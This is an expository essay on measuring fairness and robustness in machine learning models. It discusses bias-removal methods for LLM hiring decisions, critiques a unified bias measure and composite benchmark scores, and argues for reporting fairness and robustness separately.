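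Reward matching is also an imperfect definition of fairness, because two sets of replies can have the same average reward but contain different advice, especially if the reward model scores both kinds of advice the same. When the training data included prompts for which demographic details *should* matter, the model trained with reward matching was less accurate than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions that require different treatment, and its DiscrimEval gap was no smaller.

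### Fairness that disappears in a new setting

A model that passes a fairness test can fail it when conditions change. *Diagnosing Failures of Fairness Transfer Across Distribution Shift in Real-World Medical Settings* (Schrouff and others, 2022) examined this problem in two medical applications. Real settings sometimes differed in more complex ways than the single change researchers often assume, so a guarantee that covers one kind of change is less useful.

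Adding realistic details to a prompt can bring out bias in a chat model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several models to decide whether job applicants should get an interview. The applications differed only in cues to race or gender, such as names, and every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. The models showed little bias in simple prompts. When the researchers added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

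Karvonen and Marks then removed the demographic information inside the models whose parameters they could access. For each layer, they averaged the model's internal states for prompts about each of two groups and used the difference between the averages to find a direction $u$ that separates the groups. They also calculated the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction. If $v$ is the model's internal state for a new applicant, the edit replaces it with

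$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the state's position along the direction. After the edit, every applicant has the same position, $b$, whatever their race or gender. Other information in the internal state stays largely the same.

The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. This is good evidence that the method generalises, because Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Even without names, membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, had affected decisions, and the edit reduced this bias too. Most models did only slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

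These results fit the theory of fair representations. Race gave the model no information about whether an applicant was qualified, since the paired résumés were otherwise the same, so the edit had little useful information to remove. It might remove more in medicine, where sex can matter to the answer. The edit may also miss cues that the model represents differently from names and colleges. Törnberg's models favoured Black names but penalised African American English, so testing the edit on dialect would be especially informative.

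Improving a model's general reliability can also make it less sensitive to a demographic cue. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients' hospital notes recorded each of 16 diseases. Changing one gendered word altered 53.5% of its answers about hypertension, although sex is irrelevant to whether the notes record it. Their correction compares the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at an early layer with its preference at the final layer. If the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the answer further in that direction. If a preference for "yes" has not grown enough, it pushes the answer towards "no". If the two layers disagree, it does not change the answer.

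The correction fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong, without using any information about sex. The share of answers that changed with the irrelevant gendered word fell from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. It also fell for hypertension, but was still 38.0%. Flip rates like these don't show whether the model had favoured men or women.

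## Whether fairness and robustness measures should be combined

Some methods that make a model more robust also make it fairer, which raises the question of whether the two properties need separate measures. The most ambitious proposal is a single mathematical quantity that covers both. A more common one is a composite score, which turns separate measurements into one number. A third option is to test for both in the same evaluation and report the results side by side. An argument for one of these proposals may not support the others. For example, if the same training method improves both properties, that is a reason to test for both but not to average the results.

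### One quantity for both problems

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, defines a model's bias as

$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true label, and $A$ any attribute, whether protected, like race, or spurious, like the background of a photograph. The symbol $I$ stands for *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows the label. It is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. Mehta's argument runs roughly as follows:

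1. Unfairness and reliance on a shortcut both make predictions depend on an attribute even when the true label is fixed.
2. $\mathcal{B}$ measures this dependence for any attribute.
3. If two problems have nearly equal $\mathcal{B}$, worst-group accuracy will be nearly equal too.
4. One quantity can therefore stand for both problems, and a remedy for one should work for the other.

The opening claim is only partly true. As with the hospital notes, a model's errors can differ between men and women without the model using sex as a shortcut. And a filter that copies prejudiced annotators satisfies equalized odds, so its $\mathcal{B}$ is zero.

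$\mathcal{B}$ measures dependence, but it has two drawbacks as a measure of fairness. It can't be negative, so it doesn't show which group the model treats worse. It also shrinks when the group is small. For model A, the comment filter that wrongly flags 40% of harmless comments naming an identity group and 5% of the others, $\mathcal{B}$ is about 0.046 bits. If a tenth as many comments named the group, $\mathcal{B}$ would fall to about 0.006 bits, even if the error rates stayed the same.

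The claim about worst-group accuracy is the most important, and it is false. Suppose a filter gets every plain comment right and every sarcastic one wrong, regardless of the label or whether the comment names a group. Within every label and group, 1% of comments are sarcastic on one site and 40% on another. The filter's predictions don't depend on the group once the label is fixed, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero on both sites. Its worst-group accuracy is 99% on the first site and 60% on the second.

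Mehta's Theorem 2 limits the difference in worst-group accuracy to

$$\delta = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference in bias between the two problems and $\eta$ is the overlap between their inputs. In the example $\epsilon$ is zero, so the theorem predicts no difference at all, and the real difference is 39 points. Low overlap can't explain this. If plain comments are alike on both sites, and sarcastic ones are too, the overlap is 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61, and Mehta expects the theorem to fail only below about 0.2. The trouble is that $\mathcal{B}$ compares groups within one data set and contains no information about how hard that data set is.

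The proof has two errors. One concerns Fano's inequality, which sets a *minimum* on a model's error rate: if the predictions leave much uncertainty about the label, the model must make some mistakes. Mehta uses it to set a maximum:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{worst}} \le \frac{H(Y \mid A) + \mathcal{B}}{\log 2}$$

$H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. For a filter that flags nothing on the 10,000-comment site where model A was compared with the others, $\mathcal{B}$ is zero and the right-hand side is 0.52. But the filter misses every toxic comment, so its error rate in the worst group is 1.

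The later steps don't depend on this inequality, but they contain the other error. Mehta first bounds the difference between the two problems by an expression that depends on the overlap, then replaces that expression with one that vanishes when the biases are equal. Mehta justifies the replacement by the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information, but this theorem doesn't imply that two equally biased data sets are equally difficult.

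A corollary offers a formula for converting a spurious correlation into an equivalent imbalance between groups. If $\alpha$ is the difference between the attribute's frequency in the two labels, the ratio of positive to negative examples that have the attribute should be

$$r \approx \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

When the two frequencies add up to 100%, such as 90% and 10%, the formula follows from the definitions, so it describes a single correlation in two notations and doesn't connect two different problems. When they don't, the formula can be badly wrong. On the site of 10,000 comments, 400 toxic comments and 600 harmless ones name the group, so the ratio is 0.67, but the formula gives 0.24.

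Mehta's reported experiments look much better than the theory. For six pairs of data sets, the predicted difference in worst-group accuracy is within half a point of the observed one. However, the paper defines agreement as a difference of at most 3 points, yet counts differences of 3.7, 5.1 and 5.8 points as agreement. It gives 5.1 points as the difference between CelebA and CivilComments, but its table of worst-group accuracies implies 10 to 12 points, depending on the training method. According to the same table, every result comes from ResNet-50, a network for images, although CivilComments is text and another of the data sets is a census table. The theorem also requires both problems to have the same kind of input, but CelebA contains photographs and CivilComments contains written comments. These results are not a good reason to believe that the theorem works in practice despite the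 problems with its proof.

Researchers can still use $\mathcal{B}$ to check for equalized odds, and the same software will work for race and for photograph backgrounds. But they have to calculate $\mathcal{B}$ separately for each attribute, and they also need to know how accurate the model is.

### One score for ranking models

The argument for composite scores is more practical. A developer can usually deploy only one model, and the most accurate candidate is rarely the fairest, so choosing one means trading accuracy against fairness. A published formula for that trade-off would prevent researchers from picking whichever rule favours their own method.

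*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) shows that which debiasing method looks best can depend on the rule used to select a model. The researchers compared four methods on the *Bias in Bios* collection, with people divided into four groups by gender and economic status. Each method can produce many versions of a model, with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, so the researchers had to select one version per method. They tried seven selection rules that earlier papers had used or could have used, such as "the most accurate" or "the fairest within 10 points of the original accuracy". Each method came out best under at least one rule.

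Their preferred score for a single model is the *distance to the optimum*:

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(1-\text{performance})^2 + (1-\text{fairness})^2}$$

A perfect model has a distance of 0. A model that is better than another on one property and no worse on the other always has a smaller distance, which is an advantage over choosing by eye from a graph. To compare whole methods, Han and colleagues also calculate the area under each method's curve of performance against fairness, which avoids selecting a single version of each method. The two scores produced different winners, because the method with the smallest distance had only the second-largest area.

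Publishing a formula makes the choice visible but doesn't justify it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DTO assumes users care equally about performance and fairness. DTO can also hide which property a model lacks. In the results of *fairlib* (2022), a software library for testing debiasing methods, two models for classifying the sentiment of tweets have DTO scores of 26.59 and 26.60, although one is slightly more accurate and the other is 1.5 points fairer. That difference is small, but the formula could hide a much larger one in the same way.

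A combined score also depends on the details of its formula. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) divides each model's accuracy and fairness by the best result for that data set before calculating the distance, so a new best result changes every other model's score. Han and colleagues also found that earlier work had used nine ways of combining the results for different groups, including the average gap, the largest gap and the lowest score.

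The comment filters show how much such choices matter. The table compares models A, B (the levelled-down filter) and C with a filter that flags nothing. Fairness here is one minus the largest gap in error rates. It is combined with worst-group accuracy by averaging, or with average accuracy by DTO.

| Filter | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Fairness | Average of worst-group accuracy and fairness | DTO (lower is better) |
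|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91.6% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Model C | 94.1% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.825 | 0.16 |
| Flags nothing | 87% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Model C beats model B by at least 20 points on every kind of comment, but its average is only 0.025 higher. Model A is never less accurate than model B, yet it scores far lower, because being equally bad for everyone raises model B's average. DTO ranks models A, B and C sensibly but puts the useless filter above all of them. If we used the average of the two error-rate gaps instead of the larger one, model C's distance would fall to about 0.10 and it would rank first, so this choice would determine whether the site has a working filter.

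No sensible developer would deploy a filter that flags nothing, as defenders of DTO can point out, but the developer would have to look at the separate figures to notice the problem.

### The missing unit

An accuracy of 80% and a fairness gap of 15 points measure different things, even though both are percentages. Adding them requires deciding how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth. Benchmark designers have tried several ways to avoid this decision.

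Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, borrowed one from economics. Their platform measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The fairness score was the share of predictions that stayed the same after a swap of names or gendered words, and the robustness score was the share that stayed the same after typing errors and small rewordings. They estimated an exchange rate between each measure $M$ and performance, converted everything into points of performance, and took a weighted average:

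$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_M w_M \cdot \frac{M}{\text{rate}(M)}$$

To find the rate, they ranked the models by performance and compared each one with the next. If fairness changes by an average of half a point for every point of performance, a point of fairness is worth two points of performance. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four measures share the rest.

These rates come from whatever models people have submitted, so they can change even if nobody's opinion about fairness does. If later submissions differ more in fairness, so that it changes by two points for every point of performance, a point of fairness will be worth only half a point of performance. The method also ignores the direction of a change. When one model is both fairer and more accurate than the next, the calculation still treats the difference in fairness as though fairness had been given up to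 gain accuracy.

The scores also had a more visible problem. A program that gives the same answer to every question got 100 for both fairness and robustness, because edits can't change its answer. On sentiment classification its Dynascore was 57.9, slightly above the 57.4 of FastText, a simple classifier whose performance was 17 points higher. Ma and colleagues had given performance half the weight partly to keep such degenerate models from winning, and it did keep them out of first place, which went to the best language models on every task. Users can also change the weights, which answers the complaint that the defaults are arbitrary, but they need to look at the separate measures to know what to change.

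Ma and colleagues hesitated to include fairness because a crude measure might give people false confidence, but they decided that an imperfect measure was better than none. This is a good argument for measuring fairness, but it would apply equally if they had measured fairness and left it out of the total.

Another way around the problem is to compare ranks. The *mean win rate* is how often a model beats another model on the same test, averaged over all the tests. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose it because they considered averaging different metrics semantically dubious. They note that a win rate can't be interpreted without the list of models in the comparison. It also ignores the size of a win, so a model that is 0.1 points fairer than its rival and 30 points less robust gets one win and one loss.

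*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 4. For a fairness gap $v$, the score falls by one for every quarter of a budget $B$ that the gap uses up. Model C's gap of 0.15 would score 3 with a budget of 0.6 and 1 with a budget of 0.2. The common scale makes the scores look comparable, but they depend on someone's decision about how large a gap counts as bad. The framework also lets certain failures override the other scores, which improves on simple averaging because good results elsewhere can't make up for those failures.

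Many evaluations average fairness and robustness scores. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) scores small language models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness and averages the four. Two compressed versions of Google's Gemma model have overall scores of 60.5% and 61.4%. Their robustness scores are almost the same, but their fairness scores are 38.4% and 54.5%. Anyone choosing between them for work that affects people would want to know about this fairness gap, which the overall scores don't show.

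### Testing for both and reporting each

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tested fairness and robustness in almost the same way but reported the results separately. The researchers edited each test question in several ways and recorded the model's accuracy on the version it did worst on (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). To test robustness, they made changes such as misspelling words or altering capitalisation. To test fairness, they rewrote questions in African American English or swapped terms associated with race and gender. Where a data set recorded which group a text came from or mentioned, they also compared accuracy between groups.

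Much of the case for merging the measures still holds under this design. The same software runs both tests, so a developer who builds one has already built most of the other. Fairness, when defined as stability under certain edits, is also a special case of robustness. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) explicitly defines fairness as the robustness of predictions to sensitive attributes, though it too scores the two separately.

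Across 30 models, HELM found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness. The shorter HELM Lite therefore left out the input edits used to test fairness and robustness. If the three measures nearly always agree, reporting all of them seems redundant, and this may be the best empirical argument for combining fairness and robustness measures.

However, the correlation between accuracy and fairness is partly built into the measures. The fairness score is a model's accuracy on the worst version of each question, which can't be higher than its ordinary accuracy, so inaccurate models always get low fairness scores. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the questions are in African American English, and another's falls from 70% to 69%. The first model gets the higher fairness score, even though its accuracy drops ten times as much for speakers of the dialect.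 Correlating accuracy with the drop would be a better test of whether fairness should be reported separately.

HELM's results also include cases where more accurate models showed more bias. On a test of social stereotypes, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices. The most accurate, an early OpenAI model called text-davinci-002, got 89.5% right. A developer who used accuracy as a substitute for a bias test would have chosen the models that showed this bias.

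Another case shows why the two kinds of test should at least be run together. Meta's OPT model classified the toxicity of CivilComments about equally well whether they mentioned Black people (51.3% accuracy) or white people (50.8%). With misspellings and similar edits, its accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments about Black people and 24.3% for comments about white people. A fairness comparison on the unedited comments would have missed this gap, and a robustness test on all the comments together would have shown the drop but not that it was larger for one group. The model was no better than guessing even without the edits, so nobody should have used it as a filter, but a better model could have the same problem.

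Separate reporting doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep measuring. HELM Lite dropped both tests, and HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* announced that its leaderboards would receive no new evaluations from June 1, 2026. Supporters of composites argue that a fairness score is harder to ignore when it affects a model's rank. This is plausible for a leaderboard that already includes fairness, but a composite's designers can leave it out, and readers may not notice. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2025) combine calibration, robustness and uncertainty, but not fairness, into a "Composite Reliability Score" for models that they say are increasingly used in healthcare, law and finance.

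Reporting fairness and robustness separately can still leave different measures combined within each score. *UniComp* (2026), which tests compressed language models, averages stereotyping, disparagement and preference bias into one fairness score. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* combines demographic parity with equalized odds, although a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ. A separate fairness score can therefore hide a conflict between two definitions of fairness, just as a combined score can hide a conflict between fairness and robustness.

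### Shared methods and different reasons

The best reason to bring fairness and robustness research together is that each can use the other's methods. Reweighting and worst-group training have helped with both demographic bias and spurious features, and under some assumptions about how the data arose, equalized odds and robustness require the same thing.

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, extend this to deliberate attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to the input to cause errors. On CelebA, small changes to the photographs raised the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86, so a model that is fair on ordinary data can be very unfair on slightly altered data. Chai and Wang also prove that, under a smoothness assumption, training a model to resist attacks on its accuracy limits the effect of attacks on its fairness, and vice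 versa.

Fairness and robustness are only partly connected. An attack on fairness raises the scores of the advantaged group and lowers those of the disadvantaged group, while an attack on accuracy pushes each score away from the correct answer. Both attacks lower the score of a qualified applicant from the disadvantaged group, but if the applicant is from the advantaged group, the fairness attack raises the score and the accuracy attack lowers it. Chai and Wang find that the two attacks push in the same direction for only four of the eight combinations of group, label and prediction. For the other four, the guarantee depends on how similar the two groups' inputs are.

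Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such trade-offs in eight tabular datasets on subjects such as mortgages and medical spending. None of the four types of model they tested was best on every measure. Reweighting the data reduced bias but often made the models easier to attack, sometimes much easier. They measured resistance to attack on only 20 records per run, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who reported only an average of the fairness and robustness scores could have seen no change when fairness improved and resistance to attack fell.

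A deeper objection to averaging is that people care about fairness and robustness for different reasons. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Robustness matters because a model has to work in conditions its developers didn't test. Losing some reliability in one setting can be worth it for a gain in another.
2. Fairness matters because particular people can complain about how the model treats them. A benefit to someone else doesn't answer that complaint.
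3. In an average, a gain in robustness can cancel a loss in fairness.
4. An average will therefore sometimes favour a model although some people have an unanswered complaint against it.

The contrast in the first two steps is too sharp. Robustness failures also hurt people, as when a diagnostic model stops working at a new hospital, and those patients have a complaint too. Someone who thinks that only total harm matters will also say that benefits to others count. But this person has no reason to average the usual measures either. A gap of 10 points does much more harm in hiring than in sorting film reviews, so the weights would have to come from estimates of harm in each use. None of the composites above includes such estimates.

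A developer can also choose a model without combining the measures into one score. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) discusses the same problem for accuracy, speed and cost in search engines. One option is to set a minimum for one measure and rank the systems that meet it by another. A weighted score also ranks the systems that miss the minimum, but this is not very useful for a comment filter. If a site requires at least 75% of harmless comments about any group to get through and at least 75% of toxic ones to be caught, only model C of the four filters passes. Someone has to defend the 75%, but people affected by the filter can understand it and argue about it, which is harder with an exchange rate between measures.

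### What to report about a hiring tool

Suppose an employer is choosing between two software tools that recommend applicants for interviews. The employer tests both on current applications and on applications for a different job, which is new to both tools.

| Result | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women recommended | 60% | 78% |
| Qualified men recommended | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on applications for the other job | 88% | 70% |

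Someone who follows Mehta would calculate how much each tool's recommendations depend on sex among equally qualified applicants. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, half of them are women, and tool X treats unqualified men and women alike, this dependence is about 0.009 bits for tool X. Few employers would guess from this figure that the tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. The same formula can measure dependence on which job an application is for, but the employer would still have two numbers to compare.

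A composite score can be the same for two tools with opposite faults that need different remedies. Suppose the composite averages the accuracy on the other job with one minus the gap between men and women. Tool X gets (0.88 + 0.80)/2 and tool Y gets (0.70 + 0.98)/2, which are both 0.84. The employer could use tool Y safely by keeping it to the job it was tested on. Restricting tool X in this way wouldn't help, because it is unfair to the women applying now.

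A test labelled as a fairness test can still merge the two kinds of measure, as the contact-centre audit by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues does. Only four of its 13 kinds of edit concern a protected attribute. The others change things like the employee's politeness, past scores or job title, and the overall flip rate averages all 13. Past performance had one of the largest effects, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. An evaluator of a single call arguably should ignore the employee's record, but being swayed by it is a different fault from being swayed by ethnicity. A hiring tool could score badly on such a test for reacting to a candidate's previous job title, which employers are usually entitled to consider.

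Separate figures would let the employer reject tool X for its treatment of women and limit where tool Y is used. They would also help a rejected applicant, who can't tell from a combined score of 0.84 whether the tool treated women worse than men. If she brought a disparate-impact claim, the tool's accuracy on another job wouldn't explain the unequal results.

The table still doesn't show how tool Y treats men and women who apply for the other job, which the employer needs to know. Singh and colleagues found that fairness often got much worse when the data changed, so a gap of 2 points on current applications is weak evidence about new ones. If tool Y recommended 70% of qualified men for the other job but only 40% of qualified women, the employer would discover this only by measuring fairness and robustness in the same test.
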